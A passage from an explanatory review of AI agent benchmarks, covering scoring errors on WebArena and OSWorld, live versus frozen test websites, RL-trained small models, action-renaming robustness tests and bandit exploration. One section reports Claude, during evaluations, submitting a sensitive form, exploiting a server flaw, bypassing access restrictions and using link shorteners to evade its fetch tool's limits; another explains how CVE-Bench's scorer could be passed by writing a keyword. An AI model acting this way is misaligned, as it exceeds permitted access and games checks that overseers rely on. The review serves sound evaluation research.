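| OSWorld, browser tasks (computer use) | changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

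The figures for SWE-Lancer and tau-bench show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw. They do not show that any published score was wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from re-examining the work of existing systems. The count of seven flawed benchmarks out of ten is therefore little help in judging how far to distrust a particular result. It does show that popular benchmarks can be flawed, because Zhu and colleagues chose ones that leading AI companies use or that had won awards.

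The checklist can also help repair a test. CVE-Bench has agents attack vulnerable websites, in some tasks by making a database pause with the command SLEEP. The scoring program searched the database's log for that word, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw raised measured success by 32.5 points.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures on WebArena

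WebArena's scoring counts some failed runs as successes and some successful runs as failures. The clearest evidence comes from an expert review of 1,302 recorded runs on five web benchmarks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the review's results for four models. The paper's WebArena percentages are consistent with the following counts, which total 310 runs.

| | Experts judged it a success | Experts judged it a failure |
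|---|---|---|
| Program reported success | 64 | 17 |
| Program reported failure | 55 | 174 |

About one in five of the successes the program reported was wrong, and so was about one in four of the failures. It mislabeled more successes as failures than failures as successes, so it reported a much lower overall success rate (26%) than the experts did (38%).

The errors did not affect all models equally. The experts judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs successful, compared with 30.8% under the program's scoring. For Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, the two figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. Claude's lead was therefore about 22 points according to the experts but only about 1 point according to the program. Scoring errors can hide a real difference between agents, and adding the same correction to every score would not restore it.

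Some of the mistakes come from the tasks themselves. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or wrong reference answers. In one task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this cannot be done, because the shop does not sort by rating and has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was therefore marked as failing.

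Task order can affect WebArena scores as well. Kapoor and colleagues found that the benchmark's forum limits how often a user can post, so posting tasks are more likely to fail if an agent does them one after another. They also found that STeP's developers had left out eight tasks and marked some incorrect results as correct.

Two audits from 2026 looked only at failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs scored as failures on five benchmarks. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' judgments.

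The July study found that 23 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a confidence interval of 10% to 22%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the program had rejected it, and in the other seven the task could not be done. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery information. Of the 23 WebArena verdicts checked, 5 were wrong, including one that rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. None of the 24 verdicts checked from WorkArena, which tests records in business software, were wrong. These samples are small, and the confidence interval for WebArena alone is 10% to 42%.

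In October, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported a human review of every failed run by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The scaffold kept a written record of the agent's progress. In half of the conditions, it also gave the agent guidance for the task, such as a useful route through the site, but not the answer.

| Step limit | Guidance | Successes, original scoring | Successes after review |
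|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 | yes | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 | no | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 | yes | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The review raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 points. Reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. Typically, the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format or made a change that the program missed. Reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures (10%), which is at the bottom of Dong and colleagues' interval for WebArena.

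The original scoring also made ten extra steps appear to hurt the agent without guidance, which succeeded on six fewer tasks. With the corrected scores, the difference was one task. The gain from guidance was still too small to rule out chance at either step limit.

Neither audit could detect false successes, because the reviewers did not check runs that had passed. Their corrections could therefore only raise scores, and the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high if WebArena also accepts wrong results as often as the expert review suggests. A full correction requires reviewing a sample of both passed and failed runs.

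### Repairing the scoring

*WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks and a new scoring program. The developers clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced keyword matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a price. When a task requires a change to the website, the program now checks the site's stored data. For the one agent they evaluated, this reduced the number of successes wrongly scored as failures by about 11%. They also selected 137 hard tasks that cost 83% less to run than the full set.

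According to the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent must now give, along with its answer, the type of operation it performed and a status, such as success, item not found or permission denied. Previously, "N/A" covered every kind of impossible task, so an agent could pass without identifying why the task was impossible. The change makes a lucky pass less likely, but it also means the benchmark partly tests whether the agent can follow the response format.

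Language models can do part of the checking. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified a different data file from the one used in the reference solution. In another, the instructions called for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program checked for drug names.

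Nine subject experts had helped review ScienceAgentBench before its release. It is one of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 30% and the cheaper o4-mini 27%, a gap of about three tasks. Twelve defects could easily have a larger effect on the scores than that. Auditing 50 tasks in a second benchmark cost less than $15, but an expert still has to decide which of the reported defects are real.

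### Live websites or frozen copies

Xue and colleagues argue for testing agents on live websites. They say private copies cover too few sites because modern websites are hard to reproduce in full. Saved pages are worse, since an agent can only follow the path that someone recorded. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and people judged every run.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the new tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and Browser Use completed 30.0%. The other three agents, including SeeAct, which was already more than a year old, also scored about 30%. Developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% for Operator and Browser Use on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark.

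This is good evidence that the earlier results were too optimistic, but it does not show that frozen websites inflate scores, because WebVoyager also uses live websites. Its problems were that it covered only 15 sites and many of its tasks were easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks and 22% of a sample of their own. In the main experiment, they told the agents not to use Google, to test how well the agents could navigate a site, so the lower scores partly reflect this restriction.

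WebVoyager's automatic judge also made agents look more successful than they were. It relied on the agent's final message, which sometimes described things the agent had not done, and when run on GPT-4o it agreed with human judges only 74% of the time. Xue and colleagues' judge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded, without using the final message. With a stronger model, it agreed with people about 86% of the time. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that ambiguous tasks and differences in how testers ran the WebVoyager benchmark also made published results hard to compare.

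Tests on live websites also become outdated. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They promise to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable but means that scores from different years will refer to partly different tasks. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 failures on AssistantBench came from the state of the web. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on Google.

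For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark developers in their checklist to freeze the environment on release and to avoid websites that keep changing. Their strongest example is OSWorld, where an agent lost 28 points on the browser tasks because websites had changed. Miyai and colleagues chose WebArena's private copies of websites for a similar reason. Their tasks require collecting a lot of information, such as the review scores of a whole category of products, and on a real site the correct answer might change from day to day. But they accept that ordinary navigation needs testing on real websites.

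Freezing a website also has drawbacks. Even with a private copy, parts that testers have to download can become unavailable, as happened with WebArena's Wikipedia data. A copy is also unrealistically reliable. *WAREX* describes a way to add common faults, such as network errors, server failures and unexpected pop-ups, to existing benchmarks. Success rates on WebArena and two other benchmarks dropped significantly when these faults were added. Because the tester controls the faults, every agent can face the same ones, which isn't possible on a live website, but the test covers only the kinds of faults the tester thought of.

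To find out whether a new version of an agent is better than the last one, a developer needs to test both on the same pages. Estimating how often the agent will succeed for a customer this month requires a test on current websites, with the date reported alongside the result.

Agents can also cause harm, which has little to do with their accuracy. GAIA avoids tasks that change real websites, but an agent can take actions its task doesn't require. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool.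 Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, but they would be hard to see in a success rate. A test like GAIA checks only the answer, so an agent that reaches protected data and returns the right answer passes. Southern (2026) reported two days later, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A private copy would not have stopped Claude from submitting the form, but nobody outside the test would have received it.

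## 2025 to 2026: high scores from training in the test environments

By 2026 many researchers were using reinforcement learning to train small models in ALFWorld and WebShop, then testing them in the same two environments. One such model scores far above the figures usually quoted for GPT-4o, and in WebShop it also beats the human experts' scores from 2022. The gains on these tasks are real, but the comparison with general models relies on old figures that papers copy from one another. Some trained agents also failed almost completely when a few commands were renamed.

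### Learning from a group of attempts

Shridhar and colleagues gave up on reinforcement learning in ALFWorld because their small network almost never produced a valid command by chance. Modern language models start with some successes to learn from. *Depth Before Breadth* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, wins 14.8% of the household games before any training on them.

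Most of the recent methods are variants of *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, usually eight, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. The environment gives each attempt a reward R, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the attempt's *advantage*, A = (R − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
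4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

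The weakness of this method is that it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds a mug, heats it and puts it on the wrong table, training discourages all three actions. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to a step in a failed attempt if it resembles a step in a successful one. It builds on GiGPO, which also compares actions taken in the same situation during different attempts. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the game's replies. It penalises actions that produce "Nothing happens" and rewards those that produce "You open" or "You pick up".

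In *Depth Before Breadth*, Siyuan Du and colleagues train the agent from the end of the task backwards. They place it a few steps before the end of a successful attempt and let it practise finishing. Each time it finishes reliably enough, they move the starting point back three steps, until the agent can do the whole task. In a second stage, the agent practises from situations it has reached through its own choices, which may not appear in the successful attempt. DAgger had handled such situations by asking an expert for advice.

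The program also tries two continuations from each situation the agent reaches, so it can evaluate whether the opening moves led to a promising position separately from whether the agent finished well. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the shop, backward training alone gave a success rate of 68.8%. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and adding the separate evaluations raised it to 80.2%.

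### A small model above GPT-4o and the human experts

| Agent | ALFWorld success rate | WebShop task score | WebShop success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.0% | 31.8 | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.3% | 42.5 | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 14.8% | 26.4 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GRPO | 77.6% | 79.3 | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained by Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 88.6 | 80.2% |
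| Qwen2.5 7B, trained by Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 92.5 | 82.6% |

These results, from November 2026, clearly show that training works. The same 7B model went from winning about one household game in seven to winning nearly all of them. The exact figures are less certain. Du and colleagues tested one trained copy of the model three times, on 128 randomly chosen tasks each time, so their reported spread of 1.2 to 1.4 points doesn't include variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues averaged over three training runs and found a standard deviation of 4.1 points for their 1.5B model in the household games.

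The household result is also a smaller advance than it looks. Du and colleagues tested in rooms seen during training, where Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 had won 91% of games in 2021 with a twentieth of the parameters. GPT-2 also had to write its commands without a list of options, while the 2026 prompt lists the actions available at each turn. The shop result is a much bigger advance, since trained agents in 2022 succeeded on only 29% of requests.

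The 7B model's 82.6% success rate on WebShop is well above the human experts' 59.6%, but that doesn't mean it shops better than a careful person, because many of the experts' failures came from impatience. The model also made more than 19,000 training attempts, some starting partway through a task, over 150 rounds with at least 16 requests each and eight attempts per request. The same kind of program rewarded these attempts and later scored the test.

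This kind of practice teaches an agent what the scoring program accepts as well as what customers want. The scoring program misses synonyms, so it underrates good human shoppers. When Yao and colleagues scored by hand, the best workers earned 89.9, slightly less than the trained model's 92.5. A program with access to the hidden attributes succeeded 87.8% of the time using the experts' searches. The model's success rate is close to that, so scores on WebShop may have little room left to improve.

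### Prompted models in 2026

Du and colleagues copied the GPT-4o and Gemini results from earlier work and did not describe the prompts. The same overall scores appear in *TIGPO* (2026), *SAPO* (2026) and the papers by Huo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, but they all come from one set of measurements, so the repetition adds no evidence. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) nevertheless uses them to argue that models trained for a specific task can surpass large general models, because its 1.5B model won 91.4% of household games, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4o.

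GPT-4, an older model, won 78% of AgentBench's household games in 2023, so 48.0% is probably a poor estimate of what a general model can do. Three papers give newer figures. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. *HarnessX* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *RELACE* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model, prompted only | Source | ALFWorld | WebShop success rate |
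|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Zhu, Hu and colleagues | 75.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | *HarnessX* | 76.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *HarnessX* | 83.6% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | *RELACE* | 86.0% | 25.3% |

In the *HarnessX* figures, a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. The success rate for a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from half the figure in the table to the full figure.

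GPT-5.6 Sol probably bought nothing in most of its failed shop episodes, either because it used up its 15 steps or because it broke the required format. Its task score was 28.0, and complete successes account for 25.3 of those points, so the other three-quarters of its episodes averaged less than 4 points out of 100. By comparison, the fixed rule from 2022, which buys the first search result, averages about 40 points on the purchases it gets wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol did buy nothing in most failed episodes, its surprisingly low success rate and task score are weak evidence of how well it chooses products.

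Zhu, Hu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. An agent had to buy yellow pillow covers and found the right product. It then opened the "Features" tab, where the "Buy Now" button does not work, and kept pressing the button until it ran out of steps. An agent with notes from earlier episodes made the same mistake once, went back to the product page and completed the purchase.

In their method, a second model writes such notes from records of earlier attempts, and the agent looks up the relevant ones before a new task. The agent's model doesn't change. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 75.4% to 96.3% in the household and from 30% to 42% in the shop. The notes came from different tasks than the ones used for scoring, but these results are from the best round, so they are probably slightly too high.

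*HarnessX* describes a similar approach, in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the scaffold after studying the agent's attempts. In the household, this raised GPT-5.4's score to 97.8% and that of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 53.0% to 97.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score in the shop, 76.0%. These figures are also the best of several rounds, and the scaffold was tuned on the same tasks used for scoring.

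So in the household, general models can roughly match the trained ones once they have some experience of the game, even if it comes only through their prompts and tools. The trained models are still ahead in the shop, but nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions. The newest general model in these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Different tests under the same names

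Recent papers use "ALFWorld" and "WebShop" for tests that differ in several ways.

| Study | ALFWorld games | WebShop requests | WebShop step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Depth Before Breadth* | 128 per run, from 140 in seen rooms | 128 per run, from 500 | 15 |
| Xu and colleagues | seen rooms | – | 15 |
| Huo and colleagues | – | – | 30 |
| *G-Skill* | all 140 in seen rooms | 64 | – |
| *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* | – | 500 | – |
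| Zhu, Hu and colleagues | 134 | 100 | 15 |
| *HarnessX* | 134, two attempts each | 100, two attempts each | – |

Yao, Zhao and colleagues tested ReAct, and Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT, on 134 games in unseen rooms, so a score of 96.1% in seen rooms is not directly comparable with those older results. Scores are also less precise when they are based on fewer requests. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 64 requests and 1.8 with 500. An agent limited to 15 steps also has less time to compare products or recover from a bad search than one allowed 30.

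Even the same method can score quite differently from paper to paper. For GRPO with the 7B model, *Depth Before Breadth* lists 77.6% in the household and 66.1% in the shop, while Huo and colleagues list 83.3% and 75.0%. The nine-point difference in the shop is more than twice the gap between the two papers' own new methods (82.6% and 78.9%). The longer step limit may explain part of this difference. *UniOPSD* (2026) reports a different pattern for a 7B model, with 82.0% in the shop but only 83.6% in the household.

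Copying results from other papers can also introduce errors. For HGPO, a rival method, Huo and colleagues list the same scores for the 1.5B and 7B models, including 91.99% in the household. Xu and colleagues quote 95.44% for the 7B version, so the lower figure is probably a copying mistake. If HGPO's score is 95.44%, Huo and colleagues' lead over it in the household shrinks from 4 points to 0.6.

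Comparisons of training methods are therefore most reliable when the same researchers run every method with the same model, tasks and step limit.

### Renaming the actions

An agent can succeed in a familiar environment because it understands what each action does, or because it has learned which words usually come next. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Weizheng Gu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which renames the actions without changing the tasks.

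In AgentBench's version of the shop, the agent normally has two actions, "search" and "click". The first variation renamed them "query" and "select", and the second used the meaningless symbols "z1" and "z2". The prompt still explained what each action did, and a program translated the new names back, so the shop worked as before. If the agent used an old name, it got an error message.

The researchers tested general models and several models that other groups had trained on recorded runs from AgentBench's environments. The table shows average rewards in the shop on a scale of 0 to 100, which include partial credit for partly correct purchases.

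| Model | Trained on recorded runs | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | no | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7b | yes | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | yes | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

AgentLM-14b scores about as well with the original names as GPT-4 did in the first AgentBench results (61.1), but it scores almost nothing with "query" and "select". GPT-3.5 scores 15 points lower than AgentLM-14b with the original names, but neither renaming reduces its score. Someone choosing between these two models by their ordinary scores would pick AgentLM-14b, which fails after a trivial change to the interface.

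Gu and colleagues also examined the agents' behavior in AgentGym, a second collection of environments with its own versions of the shop and the household. In AgentGym, the command was "press" instead of "click". One trained agent wrote "click", received the message "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead", and wrote "click" again. A trained version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, used old command names about four times per shopping task, compared with 0.4 times for the untrained version.

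### How much of the training carries over

A large drop in score does not prove that someone trained the model on the test. In the same study, GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the actions became symbols, although Gu and colleagues had not trained it on runs from the shop. In AgentGym's shop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 under both renamings.

Training can also produce gains that remain under the new names. Gu and colleagues trained several open models on AgentGym's recorded runs and tested each one before and after.

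| Model and environment | | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, shop | before training | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| | after training | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, household | before training | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | after training | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

In the shopping environment, Qwen3 14B kept more than 90% of its gain from training under both renamings, so it had learned something about shopping. In the household environment, training made Qwen3 8B slightly better with the original names but considerably worse under both renamings. With 200 games, the two losses are 2.1 and 2.9 standard errors.

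Gu and colleagues suggest that agents more reliably learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many examples. AgentGym's shop environment has two actions, and its household environment has thirteen. This explanation fits the table above, but not the collapse of the AgentLM models, whose shop environment also had only two actions.

A further experiment deepens the puzzle. The researchers offered agents the old and new names side by side and measured *interface reliance*, the agent's average preference for the old ones:

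IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log( (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ) )

Here K is the number of tasks, and n_old and n_new are the number of times the agent used old and new names on a task. An IR of 1 means no preference. Averaging the logarithms keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. If an agent used only old names on one task, 20 times, and only a new name on another, once, the two ratios would be 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is 3.2.

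In AgentBench's household environment, the two AgentLM models tested had values of 15.5 and 9.9, while GPT-3.5 had 0.96. In the shopping environment, where the AgentLM models' performance had collapsed, their values were 1.00 and 0.93, so they apparently had no overall preference for "click" when "select" was also available. A simple preference for the old names therefore does not explain why they failed when only the new names worked. Some other feature of the changed prompt may have caused the failure.

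The AgentBench household results are weak evidence. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 games rather than the 50 that the paper lists. AgentLM-14b's fall from 40% to 0% under the symbols would then be from eight wins to none, which is hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-5 mini's fall from 60% to 45% would be a difference of only three wins. Gu and colleagues also changed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" in this test, not the household commands.

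All the trained models that Gu and colleagues tested had learned by copying recorded runs. Du and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from the results. This might make an agent less dependent on exact wording, but it might also make it more dependent, because reinforcement learning can reward any habit that works in the training environment.

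### Training for the interface an agent will use

These concerns may not matter to a company that wants an agent for its own shop. New employees also learn the particular software they will use, and they aren't tested on a version with renamed buttons. If the interface will stay the same, training on it is a sensible way to get a good agent. It may also be cheap, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters costs far less to run than a large general one, and Du and colleagues needed only four graphics processors for training.

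Training is harder to arrange for a real shop than for WebShop, though. Du and colleagues' method requires successful examples, the ability to restart a task from the middle, and a program to check whether each of thousands of purchases was right. WebShop provides the last two because it is a simulation with hidden labels for every product. A company would have to build a similar simulation of its own shop, and the agent would learn any mistakes in the simulation's scoring.

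Interfaces also change. A redesign that replaces "click" with "select" could disable an agent like AgentLM-14b, even though it would be harmless to most human customers. The company can check for this problem by running a renaming test before it relies on the agent and again after each redesign. If the agent fails, more training may help. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on recorded database tasks for eight passes through the data, its scores with renamed actions fell at first and later recovered. But in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with 26 renamed commands, the gap between scores with the original and renamed commands remained throughout training.

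The argument from practical use supports the claim that a small model can become very good at using one shop, but not the broader claim that it surpasses GPT-4o as an agent, because GPT-4o had no comparable practice. To test the broader claim, researchers would need to give both models experience of the same training tasks, using prompts or notes for a model they cannot retrain. They could then compare the models on new requests, with both the original button names and unfamiliar ones.

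## 2024 to 2026: testing whether an agent learns from its own decisions

Most of the benchmarks described so far start every task afresh, so their scores do not measure whether an agent improves with practice. They also show little about how well it *explores*, or takes actions partly to gain information. In ALFWorld the agent has to search for a mug, but one look in a drawer settles whether the mug is there. Other decisions give less certain feedback. If an agent tries two versions of an advertisement and the second brings a sale, it still does not know which is better.

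From 2024, researchers used simulated businesses, games without instructions, and repeated choices between a few options to test whether agents learn from their own decisions. In the repeated choices, the simplest of these tests, many models settled on one option too early, even when they could describe a better strategy. The best models of late 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, but their performance still depends on the scaffold.

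### Two options and 100 rounds

In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent faces the same options in every round. It picks one and gets a random reward, whose average depends on the option. It never sees what the other options would have paid. *Regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with picking the best option every time. *DORA Explorer* (2026) gives the usual formula:

R_T = T μ* − E[ μ_{a₁} + μ_{a₂} + … + μ_{a_T} ]

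T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ_{aₜ} is the average reward of the option chosen in round t. E means the expected value.

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 60% and the other with a probability of 40%. Each choice of the worse option lowers the expected reward by 0.2. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always chose the better option would have an expected total of 60, and one that chose at random would have an expected total of 50, so the random agent's expected regret is 10.

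Now take an agent that tries each option once, keeps the apparent winner for the other 98 rounds, and chooses at random after a tie. The better option wins the trial with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the worse one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining 0.48 are ties, half of which end well. The agent therefore keeps the better option 60% of the time, and its regret is

0.2 + 98 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 8.

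The agent has learned something, but it loses almost as much as one that chooses at random. If it tries each option ten times before committing, it loses more during the trial (2 instead of 0.2), but the chance of keeping the wrong option falls from 40% to 19%, and total regret falls to about 5.

The average regret of 8 combines two very different outcomes. In 60% of runs, the agent that commits after one trial of each option loses only 0.2. In the other 40%, it loses 19.8 and can never discover its mistake, because it no longer tries the better option. Its average regret keeps growing at the same rate, reaching about 80 over 1,000 rounds.

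Good algorithms avoid this by continuing to check options they know little about. *Upper confidence bound*, or UCB, gives each option a score made up of its average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average reward + α √( ln t / N )

Here t is the round, N is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 1 and, after 100 rounds, one option has given a reward 60% of the time in 80 tries and the other 40% in 20 tries. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so UCB tries the apparently worse option again. Another common algorithm, *Thompson sampling*, draws a plausible average reward for each option based on the results so far and picks the option with the highest draw. With both algorithms, the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

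*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, too, struggled with two-option bandits when the gap between the options was 0.2.

### Exploring from the prompt alone

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. In each of 100 rounds, the model received a description of the problem and the history so far, then chose a button. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the text in its prompt.

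The researchers varied the prompt in five ways. They presented the choices as either buttons or advertisements, and some prompts hinted that exploring was useful, replaced the list of past rounds with a summary for each choice, asked the model to reason first, or asked for probabilities instead of a single choice. They ran each of the ten main GPT-4 prompts only ten times because of the cost.

With so few runs, total reward is an unreliable measure. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a poor button and 1 means always pressing the best one, luck alone typically shifts the score of a 100-round run by about 0.25. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour that would keep rewards low over a longer run. One such behaviour was never pressing the best button in the second half of the run. Another was continuing to press all five buttons about equally often, which they measured by comparing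 the least-used button's share of presses with an equal share.

| Agent | Runs that never used the best button in the second half | Least-used button (1 = equal share) | Median reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule (always the best average so far) | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
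| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy rule did. In a longer test of 500 rounds, it did so in more than 60% of 20 runs. Asking for probabilities fixed this, but GPT-4 then failed to concentrate on the better buttons. The only prompt that avoided both problems combined the hint, the summary and a strongly worded request to reason, at temperature zero.

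In the reward column, the basic prompt has a higher median than the successful one, which seems to contradict this conclusion. This happens because runs that settle on the best button early by chance do very well, and 100 rounds are too few for the failures to outweigh them. At 500 rounds, the basic prompt earned clearly less than UCB and Thompson sampling.

The evidence that the summary was essential is weaker. In a further test of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, the agent abandoned the best button in about one run with the successful prompt, and in about five when that prompt listed every past round instead of summarizing them. The difference is only 1.7 standard errors.

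A summary is also part of the scaffold, since an ordinary program counts the presses and calculates the averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is easy with five buttons but may not work when there are so many options or situations that the agent meets each only a few times. A shop with over a million products is an example.

### Giving the model a good algorithm

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models explore better with help from UCB. Each method was run 30 times on each of 16 bandit tasks. The tasks had 5 or 20 options, with either arbitrary names like "Video AA" or names of clothes. A method beats another on a task if its total reward is higher by a statistically significant amount, and its *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Neither method wins a tie, so even the best method cannot be expected to reach 100%.

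| What the model received | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| List of past rounds | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary for each option | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| UCB's average and bonus for each option | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| List of past rounds and five example runs by UCB | 27.5% | 39.1% |
| Extra training on UCB's runs | 65.6% | – |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 90.6% |

In the third row, the program had already calculated both parts of UCB's score, so the model only had to add two numbers for each option and pick the largest sum. Surprisingly, it still performed far worse than UCB. Extra training worked much better and put the smaller model, Flash, ahead of every version of Pro that had not received it.

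The calculated numbers were more useful when the best choice depended on the user. In two further tasks, based on a dataset of real ratings, the model recommended films to users with different ages, jobs and tastes. Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% with the list of past rounds to 64.3% with UCB's numbers. A plain average for each film would have been little use, because it mixes the ratings of people with different tastes.

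Nie and colleagues also measured how often the agent had chosen the best option in tasks with yes-or-no rewards. UCB had chosen it in 32.7% of rounds by round 100 and 65.0% by round 1,000. Flash, with a summary, went from 9.3% to 10.7%, so it made little use of the additional 900 rounds of experience.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

An agent may explore badly because it doesn't know how, or because it doesn't act on what it knows. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tried to separate these causes with three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. In a bandit with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. When they had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried 45%.

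The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, mostly copied actions from its history. If one action was repeated many times there, the model chose it 96% of the time, regardless of the reward it had produced. The 27-billion-parameter version largely avoided this, but it favored the best action it had already tried over any new one.

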